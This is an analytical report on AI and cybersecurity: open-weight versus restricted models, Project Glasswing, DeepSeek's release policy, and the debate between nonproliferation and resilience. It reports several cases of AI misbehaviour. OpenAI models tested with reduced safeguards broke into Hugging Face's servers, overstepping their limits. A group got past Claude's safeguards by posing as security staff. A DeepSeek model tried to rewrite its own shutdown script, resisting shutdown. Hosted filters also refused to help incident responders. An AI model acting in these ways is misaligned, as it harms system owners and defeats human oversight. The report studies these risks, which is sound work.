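Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far into the simulated network as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

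### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face found that hosted models can refuse to help defenders, after an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the systems that run its live service. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 of the intruder's actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), OpenAI has said that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards.

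The intruder ran its own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the intruder also reached production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content it opened was five datasets, though it also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets, and verified that its own published software packages were clean.

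Whether the public models had been tampered with was especially important because Hugging Face is a central hub for open-weight AI. An intruder could have replaced a popular model with a malicious version and reached everyone who downloaded it afterwards, much as the attackers who altered LiteLLM did. People who already had a copy would have been safe. Thousands of operators can run open-weight models independently and still depend on one company to distribute them.

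Hugging Face's AI tools first noticed the intrusion by linking separate security alerts. The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

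The team switched to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days. GLM-5.2 also did much of the work of deciphering the intruder's encrypted commands.

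The company ran the model in-house, so the attack records and the credentials in them stayed there and could not leak from a hosting provider the way prompts did in the Dragos study.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a capable self-hosted model before they need one. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The GTG-1002 campaign supports that caution, because the group got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as employees of security firms. A filter that let through anyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in would let such groups through too.

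The software developer Simon Willison thinks the intrusion is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security (Willison (2026)). It is good evidence that open weights can help in an emergency. But the account comes from a company whose business depends on open models, and nobody has compared GLM-5.2's work with that of a hosted model with its filters off. The intruder used closed models, so the case can't show how much attackers gain from published weights.

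### Access for vetted defenders

Hosts could avoid such refusals by checking in advance who their customers are. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to SC Media. Anthropic has a similar programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals doing legitimate work.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected that defenders under attack need near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes, and that an application process is too slow. Companies could apply for access before anything goes wrong, but many won't expect to need it. Those that do apply would still have to send their records to an outside company.

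Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricts access further. It gives selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview, the model that members of the online forum got into, so that they can repair important software before attackers have a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project began with roughly 50 partners. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, each of which has to meet its conditions.

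Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those reports. About 91% described a real flaw, and 62% described one that was as serious as the model had estimated.

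Fixing the flaws has been much slower. The table covers only the open-source projects. Its June figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and its September figures come from the security company VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list.

| When | Which flaws | Reported to the software's maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | High or critical | 530 | 75 | 14% |
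| June 2026 | All | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September 2026 | All, without withdrawn reports and duplicates | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |

VulnCheck also reports that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of what Anthropic's models had found. But more than 90% of the findings had not reached a maintainer, so the figure reflects slow checking by Anthropic as well as slow repairs.

Anthropic says people are now the bottleneck, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a fix. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. The counts also miss some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

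In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that almost nothing has been patched and that the company withholds the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but outsiders can't yet check most of the flaws it has counted, or Schneier's view that Mythos Preview is no better at this work than other models.

Fixing a few flaws doesn't help much against an attacker who can find flaws as easily as the maintainers can. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If the maintainers have fixed 14, the attacker will almost certainly have found at least one that still works. If they have fixed 95, the chance is still 42%. It falls to 10% only when they have fixed 99.

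Ordinary access to a weaker model may have produced more repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the customers were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to do it.

Glasswing leaves out nearly everyone. Its members include companies whose software billions of people use, so their fixes protect many outsiders. But a hospital that isn't a member can't use Mythos Preview to look for mistakes in its own network, and software companies can't fix those mistakes for it.

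The Internet Governance Project, a research group, praises Glasswing for giving a powerful tool directly to defenders, but thinks Glasswing's "club governance" needs to change. The group is more critical of a US executive order from June 2026. Under the order, developers can give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The group expects this to delay tools that defenders need and to invite political influence.

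### How long the head start lasts

A restricted model gives its users an advantage only until attackers can get an equally capable model. Another developer may release a similar closed model, but its host could still monitor it for misuse. Attackers who want to avoid this monitoring need an open-weight model, so the advantage over them lasts until one is equally capable.

AISI measured that lag with two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer result, from October 2026, for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

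| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

A reasonable estimate of the lag for hacking is therefore about half a year. The two organisations use different tests, so the table can't show whether the lag has grown since the middle of the year.

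*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the lag also depends on how it is defined. Suppose closed models reach a score of 50 in January and 60 in June, and no open-weight model reaches 50 until November, when one scores 60. The open-weight model is five months behind the closed model it matches, but defenders had ten months before any open-weight model could do what a score of 50 requires.

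If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have been due in October or November 2026. This is only a projection, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

Half a year is a short time for repairs. Healey estimates that organisations take an average of 243 days, or eight months, to install a patch. Even if a maintainer had fixed a flaw on the first day of Glasswing, many machines could still have been unpatched when open-weight models caught up.

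Attackers may not need a model that can find new flaws, since they can work from published fixes. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

Defenders who rely on open-weight models also have tools that are about half a year behind the best closed ones. This lag doesn't always matter. For example, GLM-5.2 was weaker than the newest closed models, but it could still analyse the records of an attack that some of those models carried out.

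The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over whether defenders or attackers benefit sooner. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Delangue is right that defenders can share a tool, but each organisation still has to install it and act on what it finds. Open weights probably therefore help defenders most with work that one team can finish alone, such as investigating a break-in. A sudden improvement in hacking ability is likely to help attackers first, because they can use it immediately while defenders wait for fixes.

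### Why open weights do not decentralise AI

Publishing a model's weights gives more people control over how they run it, but not the means to build the next one. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, made this argument in *Nature* with Meredith Whittaker and David Gray Widder. She returns to it in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*. Large technology companies still own most of the computing power, and outsiders know almost nothing about developers' training data. In her view, open weights alone allow "little more than tinkering at the edges".

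The concentration of chip ownership supports her point about computing power. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can adapt it but could not train its successor without an enormous number of chips. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, its users would keep a model that gradually fell behind. For an investigation like Hugging Face's, though, the team only needed control of a good enough model.

Myers West also rejects what she calls the security monopoly model, in which everyone relies on a few rich companies to pay for security. Her example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that protects much of the web's traffic. After the flaw was discovered in 2014, technology companies paid for maintenance, but she says the money was never enough and came only in a crisis. She argues that companies protect what helps them sell products and have little reason to protect customers from the companies'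 own data collection. AI agents make this worse because they request access to far more data.

She wants independent testing of AI systems, lasting public-interest funding for shared software, and projects that publish their data and code as well as their weights. She concedes that even full openness would not make a model's behaviour predictable. Openness is therefore less useful for AI models than for ordinary software, where a reader can often trace a fault to a particular line of code.

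Open weights can also create a monoculture. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen models, more than from any other family. Different people control these adapted models, but many may share weaknesses with the originals.

Correcting an open-weight model doesn't automatically correct the models derived from it. The developer can publish a better version, but the maker of each derivative has to repeat their adaptation on it, and anyone who built on that derivative then has to do the same. If each maker has an 80% chance of doing so, the correction reaches 80% of direct derivatives, 64% of the models built on those, and 51% of the next generation. Users may not know which model theirs came from.

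A hosted model avoids this problem, but a private copy can't receive a bad update like CrowdStrike's unless its owner installs it. Adaptation may also remove some shared weaknesses, so an attack that works on one of 100,000 derivatives may not work on all of them.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that would let it withhold the weights of its riskiest models. The document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) based on copies that other people had saved. It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force.

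DeepSeek's policy treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. The company would compare each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that each area is rated separately, so a model with modest overall scores could still face restrictions for one dangerous ability.

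| Level | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Ordinary checks |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the best closed ones | Analysis against "red lines" for unacceptable risk, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the best closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

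DeepSeek would test every model without the filters on its hosted service, because those filters don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a recent evaluation by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

Comparing new models with existing ones makes sense, since an attacker gains little from weights weaker than those already available. But the standard loosens as other developers advance. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on hacking tests and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes weights that score 70, the DeepSeek model becomes L1 and no longer needs approval.

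Only the red lines could set a lasting limit, and they depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind a decision to release an L3 model.

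Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the government to allow free release of basic models, require security reviews for the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive inside China. Foreign defenders who rely on Chinese open-weight models could then lose access to new models, though they would keep the copies they already had.

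## Should the most capable AI be kept to a few developers?

DeepSeek's policy, if it is in force, lets the company decide who can have its most dangerous models. Governments could instead make that decision themselves and limit how many companies or countries can obtain powerful AI. This is called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. It includes controls on chip exports, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on publishing their weights.

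Supporters want only a few developers to have the most capable AI so that governments can monitor them all. Critics would rather focus on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or failure and keep working.

### The argument against nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the critics' case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and reject forecasts of a sudden leap to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

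Their first premise is that governments can't enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations have published their complete code, data and training methods, and a large state can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. Inspectors can watch the data centres where developers train models, but this gets harder as training becomes cheaper. Restrictions would therefore have to become harsher to stay effective.

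Kapoor and Narayanan renewed the argument in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. This is slightly overstated, because governments can control chip sales. But chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium, since they have many harmless uses and the number needed for a given capability keeps falling.

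The second premise is that fewer developers would leave more applications dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would expose them all. This is likely but not certain. Five licensed developers could build quite different models, and open release can also leave many applications dependent on one model family, as the many adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models suggest.

The third premise is that if nonproliferation fails, a society that relied on it will face attacks with few other defences. It could fail because someone leaks the weights, an adversary learns to train an equivalent model, or the methods that make a model behave safely stop working. The premise assumes that restriction draws attention away from other defences, which neither essay measures. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic restricted a model to give defenders time for repairs.

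Narayanan and Kapoor also see nonproliferation as a mindset that affects how companies design products. For example, a developer might give a chatbot access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. This may improve the chatbot's safety decisions, but an attacker who tricks it can reach more private data. They worry that measures like this give AI systems more access and autonomy, which would make a future system harder to control.

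### What resilience would involve

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They expect three of them to help whatever happens to AI.

| Purpose | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Build knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government | Still helps |
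| Prepare for particular harms | Early warnings, AI tools for software makers to find flaws, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spread AI and authority over it | Open-weight releases, wide access for defenders, several regulators | Might make the AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor make an important concession in the last row, where they recommend pursuing those measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government could change its policy on future models, but it could not recall weights that developers had already published.

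Resilience often means defending the later steps of an attack. Someone planning a biological attack needs instructions, materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose they have an independent 10% chance of obtaining each, and so a one-in-10,000 chance of obtaining them all. If AI makes the instructions certain, the chance rises to one in 1,000. If suppliers of synthetic DNA then screen orders well enough to cut the chance of getting the materials to 1%, the overall chance returns to one in 10,000. The screening works whichever model the attacker used, and even if they used none. But if AI also made the practical skill easier to acquire, this screening alone would no longer bring the chance back down to one in 10,000.

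The 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nobody dealt with the early internet worms by restricting access to computers. Companies instead paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved their patching. Some of the automated tools were already far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems.

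Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful and that AI could upset the balance again. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, which are especially exposed, as well as for technology companies. The flaws it finds would still need to be fixed, and repairs to open-source software under Project Glasswing have been slow.

Resilience also requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to act, while a restriction may need only one government order. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not known for doing this kind of work well. They use this to explain the lack of progress so far, but it is also a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready in time.

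### The argument for restriction

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about, and he thinks this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

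Resilience measures such as DNA screening protect against attacks that people have already thought of. If a new model enables an attack that nobody has foreseen, there may be no defence at the later steps, but withholding the model would still work.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a measure needs extraordinary justification if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They ask how far supporters would go, and whether governments would ban open weights, approve every release, or restrict where AI researchers can travel. They also recall that the United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The comparison has limits, because encryption mainly protects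 people, whereas a model that finds flaws can also help attackers.

Restriction makes most sense if attack is much easier than defence. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that destroying is easier than building, so people find a new technology's harmful uses first, and society suffers a shock before its laws and habits adapt.

In that case, every additional holder of a dangerous capability adds risk. Suppose each holder has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. With five holders, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.5% a year. With 1,000 holders, it is 63%. Defences that stop 99% of those attacks would reduce the 63% to about 1%. But if the capability then spread to 100,000 holders, the chance would return to 63%, so defences have to improve as fast as the capability spreads to keep the risk from rising.

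The time available to improve it depends on how fast AI advances. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will eventually be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. If that is right, even a lead of a few months could be very valuable, because the leading developer might make enormous progress in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea. Evidence about past hacks can't settle this disagreement.

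### One regulator or several

A licensing system would let a regulator refuse a model before release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would gain lasting control over which AI research and products people can share. They would prefer several regulators, ideally competing with one another.

Having several regulators could be more or less safe than having one, depending on how their decisions combine. Suppose a regulator wrongly approves 5% of the dangerous models it examines. If three such regulators make independent mistakes and all three must approve a model, they will let through only about one dangerous model in 8,000. But if a developer needs approval from just one of the three and can apply to each in turn, about 14% will get through. Competition between regulators could therefore weaken the approval process. If all three rely on the same tests, they may also miss the same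 models, and adding regulators would then make little difference.

### One Western project or several

The most extreme form of concentration would be a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The research organisation Forethought examines this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note. The US government would either merge the existing Western projects, which are mostly American, or close all but the leading one.

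For information security, the clearest advantage of merging AI projects is a smaller attack surface. With three separate projects, a thief who gets through the security of any one may be able to steal a powerful model. A merged project would also have more money for security than any one of the three, and would probably get the government's best protection.

Attack surface grows with the total size of AI projects as well as with their number, because a thief could bribe or deceive any employee and break into any building. If the government merged three companies and then hired thousands more people, the merged project could have a larger attack surface than the three companies had together.

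One reader of the research note thought this was the wrong comparison. The reader argued that if total resources stay the same, a merged project should be easier to secure than several companies, partly because staff would need to check only one set of software libraries instead of three. One of the note's authors replied with an example in which total resources grow, with three laboratories of 100 staff each becoming a single project of 1,000 because the government spends heavily to beat China.

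This example uses invented risks to show why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose each security system has a 5% chance per year of letting a thief in, and each employee has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so. The last column shows the result if merging the laboratories doubles the number of attacks.

| Arrangement | Staff | Yearly chance of theft | If merging doubles the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
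| Three laboratories | 300 in total | 16.8% | Does not apply |
| One project of the same total size | 300 | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| One much larger project | 1,000 | 14.0% | 26.1% |

Merging alone does make theft less likely here, even if the number of attacks doubles. Before attacks double, the larger project is also slightly safer than the three laboratories, as long as it has no more than about 1,300 staff. If attacks double as well, it is much less safe. The government could offset this by halving the chance that each attack succeeds, which would return the larger project's risk to about 14%.

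Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences are ready. The same reader replied that stealing an early model might do little harm. One author agreed that an early model would be weaker, but was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous.

Attackers might also want to stop the project rather than steal from it. Forethought mentions that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI development. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a rival might launch a pre-emptive military attack if it expected one project to gain global control.

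Several projects could be well protected too. The government could secure them itself or set strict standards, which companies would have a strong commercial reason to meet. Research could also make good security cheaper. Another reader doubted that this would be enough, because a thief can target the least secure project, and each additional project employs more people who might leak its secrets.

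Forethought therefore leaves the net effect open, because the weights would be harder to steal but more people would want them. The answer may also depend on the thief. Stronger defences could shut out many criminals and smaller states but fail to stop China, which has more skill and a stronger motive. In that case, a single project would do more to prevent the general spread of dangerous AI than to protect an American lead.

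A single project would also be more vulnerable to misuse by its own leaders. Someone in charge could secretly train an AI system to serve a small group, and there would be fewer independent experts to discover it. Partly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. It accepts that it could be wrong if a single project could be secured well enough but several could not.

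One compromise it suggests is a central project that trains and tests the most capable models but shares slightly weaker ones with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would limit the project's power. But if the companies received copies of the weights, thieves could again steal them from many places.

The weights must be hard to steal however many projects there are. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking for himself when he told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence that was still developing, and the laboratories could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models getting out of control.

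### Defensive and decentralised acceleration

In *d/acc* (Vitalik, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that don't give power to a central authority. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

Buterin does not think that spreading AI is enough. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power by promising protection. This is close to the argument for restriction. But he also distrusts central control because central authorities can make serious mistakes, as when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

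He would counter a well-armed attacker by making the attack less effective. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air, people carry devices that detect the virus, and most of them take simple precautions. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters halve that number and precautions cut the remaining 1.5 by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. This defence doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker or control any AI model, but the filters must be installed beforehand.

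That could take decades, and Buterin accepts that superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He suggests two ways to gain time. One is to make AI's users, providers and developers legally liable. He would also consider extending this liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give every company a reason to secure its machines, though it would also punish some of the attacker's victims.

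His other proposal, which he would use only if liability were not enough, is a way to pause AI worldwide. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

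The pause is a central checkpoint, even though three bodies share control of it. An attacker would have to forge all three signatures to keep running during a pause, but could shut down the world's AI by disabling only one of the bodies. The bodies could also cause a shutdown accidentally. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown per year would be about 14%. Requiring any two of the three signatures would make that far less likely, but an attacker would then need to forge only two to keep running.

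Buterin calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Permanent protection would have to come from the defensive technologies.

In November 2026, Vitalik Buterin rejected the idea that responsible companies should race to build powerful AI first. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep that option open, so that such a company could use its lead to make the AI safer before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to dominate AI, because both depend on the right people staying ahead. The plan also requires the leader to keep its model weights secure, because their theft would end the lead at once. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his view.

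### Plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and author, goes further than Buterin in favour of wide access. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he contrasts a single, extremely powerful AI with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to capable models. He expects accidents and deliberate misuse in the plural world, but thinks concentrated power is the greater danger. He thinks more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore wants extremely strong evidence before anyone restricts AI.

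In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he says that several competing closed developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add further protection. He wants developers to use their AI systems to check each other's systems, and thinks wide access is the best way to help defenders secure their own sites.

If an attacker has a powerful model, potential victims should have one too. This protects a hospital that finds and fixes its flaws first. But if an attacker can try 1,000 hospitals, and 95% of them have used AI to fix the flaw that the attack exploits, the attacker can still get into 50. Having AI systems check one another would not stop someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model, and models that make similar mistakes may miss the same dangers.

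A reader of Naam's July essay objected that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with a great variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison fits a model that is mainly useful for attack, but it is less apt for one that can also repair software, because repairs can make software harder to attack, while a nuclear weapon can't make a city harder to destroy.

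Naam says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a "material extinction risk". That condition doesn't cover a person using a model to cause a lesser catastrophe, which is what most worries many supporters of restriction.

Better-designed software could address part of that worry. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Mathematical proofs show that it keeps the parts of a computer system separate, and each part gets only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over one part therefore can't easily reach the rest. Autonomous machines protected by seL4 withstood attack in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Software like this helps against any hacker, however capable their AI, but it doesn't protect against biological weapons.

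Some arrangements fall between limiting access to a few closed companies and giving it to everyone. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a publicly supported research commons, where scientists from many institutions could study and develop leading models. He takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but argues that safety comes from correcting errors and that more independent researchers would find more of them. The commons would give defenders and safety researchers access without publishing everything. It would also give thieves more people and institutions to target, and outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

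### The assumptions that decide the matter

The choice depends on how well defences work, how likely a restricted capability is to leak, and how long restriction delays its spread.

Suppose a catastrophic capability would cause 100 units of harm if attackers got it while society was unprepared, but only 15 if society was well prepared. Restricting the capability without preparing would then cause less expected harm than open access with preparation only if the chance that attackers get it anyway is below 15%. If attack is so much easier than defence that preparation cuts the harm only to 60 units, restriction does better if that chance is below 60%.

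If there is a 5% chance each month that someone steals the weights or builds an equivalent model, the total chance passes the 15% figure in the fourth month and the 60% figure in the eighteenth. Restriction alone would therefore lose its advantage after about four months if defences work well and after about a year and a half if they work badly.

It is better to both restrict access and prepare defences than to do only one, as long as the restriction doesn't slow the preparation. If the chance of a leak is 15% and preparation cuts the harm to 15 units, the expected harm is 2.25 units. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree least on this point. In their 2026 essay, they accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

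The benefit of delaying attackers depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every four months. If restriction delays attackers by seven months, roughly the recent gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models, about 30% of the flaws will remain when attackers catch up. If someone leaks the weights after one month, 84% will remain. If organisations put off repairs because of the restriction, all the flaws will remain, however long the delay.
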